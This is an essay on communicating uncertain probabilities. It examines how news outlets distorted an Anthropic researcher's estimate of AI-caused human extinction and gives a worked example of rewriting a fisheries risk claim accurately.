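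This is fairly complete for a social media post, since it gives the event, the time horizon and whose belief it is. But it has no upper end, so "more than 10 percent" fits 11 percent and 95 percent equally well. In the IPCC's vocabulary, it rules out only "very unlikely" and the terms below it. If Hubinger meant 12 percent, an American intelligence analyst would have to call human extinction within ten years "very unlikely", and a British one "highly unlikely". Both terms would be correct, but most people wouldn't read either as a warning, so a number conveys the risk of a severe event with a modest probability better than the official terms do.

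News reports then altered almost every part of the estimate. Maxwell's headline gives "10% Chance" and omits "more than". The headline of Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* gives a "double-digit" risk, which covers anything from 10 to 99 percent.

Maxwell's opening sentence also adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. Such a condition can change an estimate considerably. Christiano's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover more than tripled when he left out the efforts he expected people to make to prevent one. Hubinger didn't say whether his estimate allowed for such efforts.

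The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* credits the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the period as "this decade". The article itself correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the horizon as the next decade, so only people who stopped at the summary would have got the shorter period. Coxon had written of people who believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the summary may have combined that deadline with Hubinger's number. At a constant yearly risk, a 10 percent chance over the little more than four years from September 2026 to the end of 2030 means about 2.4 percent a year, compared with 1.05 percent a year if it covers ten years.

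The event being forecast changed more subtly. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, joins the number from the second sentence to the "could" from the first. Taken literally, the headline gives the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does so. Few readers will read it that closely, and Hubinger's own "it" isn't perfectly clear either, but anyone checking the forecast in 2036 would need to know which event was meant.

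The largest change was to present a belief as something known or calculated. The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes companies as "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, but Hubinger had written of a belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction. Some do, as the 12.8 percent simulation shows, but Hubinger's post contains no calculation. Under its headline, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked that the figure was just below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the American football playoffs. Unlike Hubinger, people who set odds for the Jets can study decades of seasons and learn within months whether they were right.

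Other reports explained the limits of such estimates. Financial Express told readers that the figure was a personal assessment, not an official Anthropic forecast or a scientific prediction, and that no hard data supported it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, depending on the speaker. It also quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, telling CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

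Even so, the same Axios article lists Hinton's figure beside Elon Musk's 20 percent, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. A reader could easily mistake these for different answers to one question. Financial Express put the words "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade" in quotation marks, though Hubinger didn't write them, just before quoting what he did write.

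### Should he have given a number at all?

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people mistakenly assume that it is an expert's estimate with evidence behind it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he sees no past cases or proven method behind such a number, and he adds that knowing a lot about alignment doesn't make somebody an expert on biology, infrastructure or government. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but he wants them to explain what could go wrong without giving a percentage.

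The press coverage gives his argument some support. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but versions without those words appeared within a day. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report, said the numbers "sounded precise" while the details of how it would happen were sparse. It quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. This claim barely is, because if humanity is still here in 2036, someone who gave 12 percent will have seen the outcome he considered 88 percent likely.

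But if the number is left out, readers will fill in their own, as Kent's colleagues did with "a serious possibility". "AI could kill all humans" is true whether the probability is one in a million or one in two, and the experiments on worldviews suggest that people would choose a probability that suits what they already think. Because Hubinger gave a number, readers at least know that he doesn't mean one in a million, and a critic such as Gold can object to it.

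Gold's complaint is also about a missing label. An expert can keep a judgement from looking like a measurement by calling it a judgement, in words close enough to the number that an editor can't easily separate them. For example, the label in "My guess is above 10 percent" is harder to cut than a disclaimer in a later post.

Axios reports that people inside a laboratory can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the company's whole next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison is partly unfair, because an aircraft maker would base such a figure on tests and crash records. But the public's reaction is reasonable, because if an informed person whose judgement one trusts sincerely puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, that is alarming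 whether or not he calculated it.

### Rewriting "studies show a 70 to 90 percent risk of loss"

A sentence like this could appear in any newspaper. It names no studies, and "show" implies that somebody measured the risk. Suppose a reporter calls the biologist and learns that the figure is her own judgement. An accurate version might read:

> The port's fisheries biologist judges that the cod stock has a 70 to 90 percent chance of falling below a tenth of its present size by 2050 if the present catch continues. She considers any figure in that range defensible and doesn't favour one. She relied on eight years of surveys of young fish and on what happened to other heavily fished stocks, but nobody has seen how cod cope with water as warm as she expects here. Two strong spawning years in the next five would bring her estimate below 70 percent.

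The first sentence supplies the source, the event, the time horizon and the condition. The second explains what the ends of the range mean, so it would differ for each of the readings set out at the start. If she had a best estimate, for example, it might read, "Her best estimate is 80 percent, and she thinks further research is unlikely to move it outside that range." The rest gives the basis for her range and what would change her mind, so the port also knows what to watch.

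If the range comes from a count, the reporter can write: "Of 60 heavily fished cod stocks that researchers followed for 25 years, 48 collapsed. This suggests a collapse rate of 70 to 90 percent among such stocks (a 95 percent confidence interval)." "Studies show" would then be fair, but the report should also name whoever judged that the stock in question resembles those 60.

An editor may object that the biologist's paragraph is 95 words long instead of ten, and that readers won't take a statement with so many qualifications as a warning. The objection is right in an emergency. A tsunami siren doesn't need to convey uncertainty, because officials decided beforehand what people should do when they hear it. And Howe and colleagues did find that one further admission of uncertainty could cancel the benefit of an honest range.

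However, that finding describes the loss of a gain in trust, which doesn't mean that people ignore the warning. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a simulation in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included a probability. One likely reason is that a false alarm reduces trust in a forecaster less if the forecaster said "70 percent" than if they said ice was coming. Hubinger's post included the word "personally", a time horizon and an inexact number, and it still alarmed people around the world.

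Some qualifications can come later. The port's council needs the whole paragraph because it must decide about the catch. A headline has room for the details whose omission would most mislead readers, as in "Biologist puts chance of cod collapse by 2050 at 70 to 90 percent if catches don't fall," which is seven words longer than the original.
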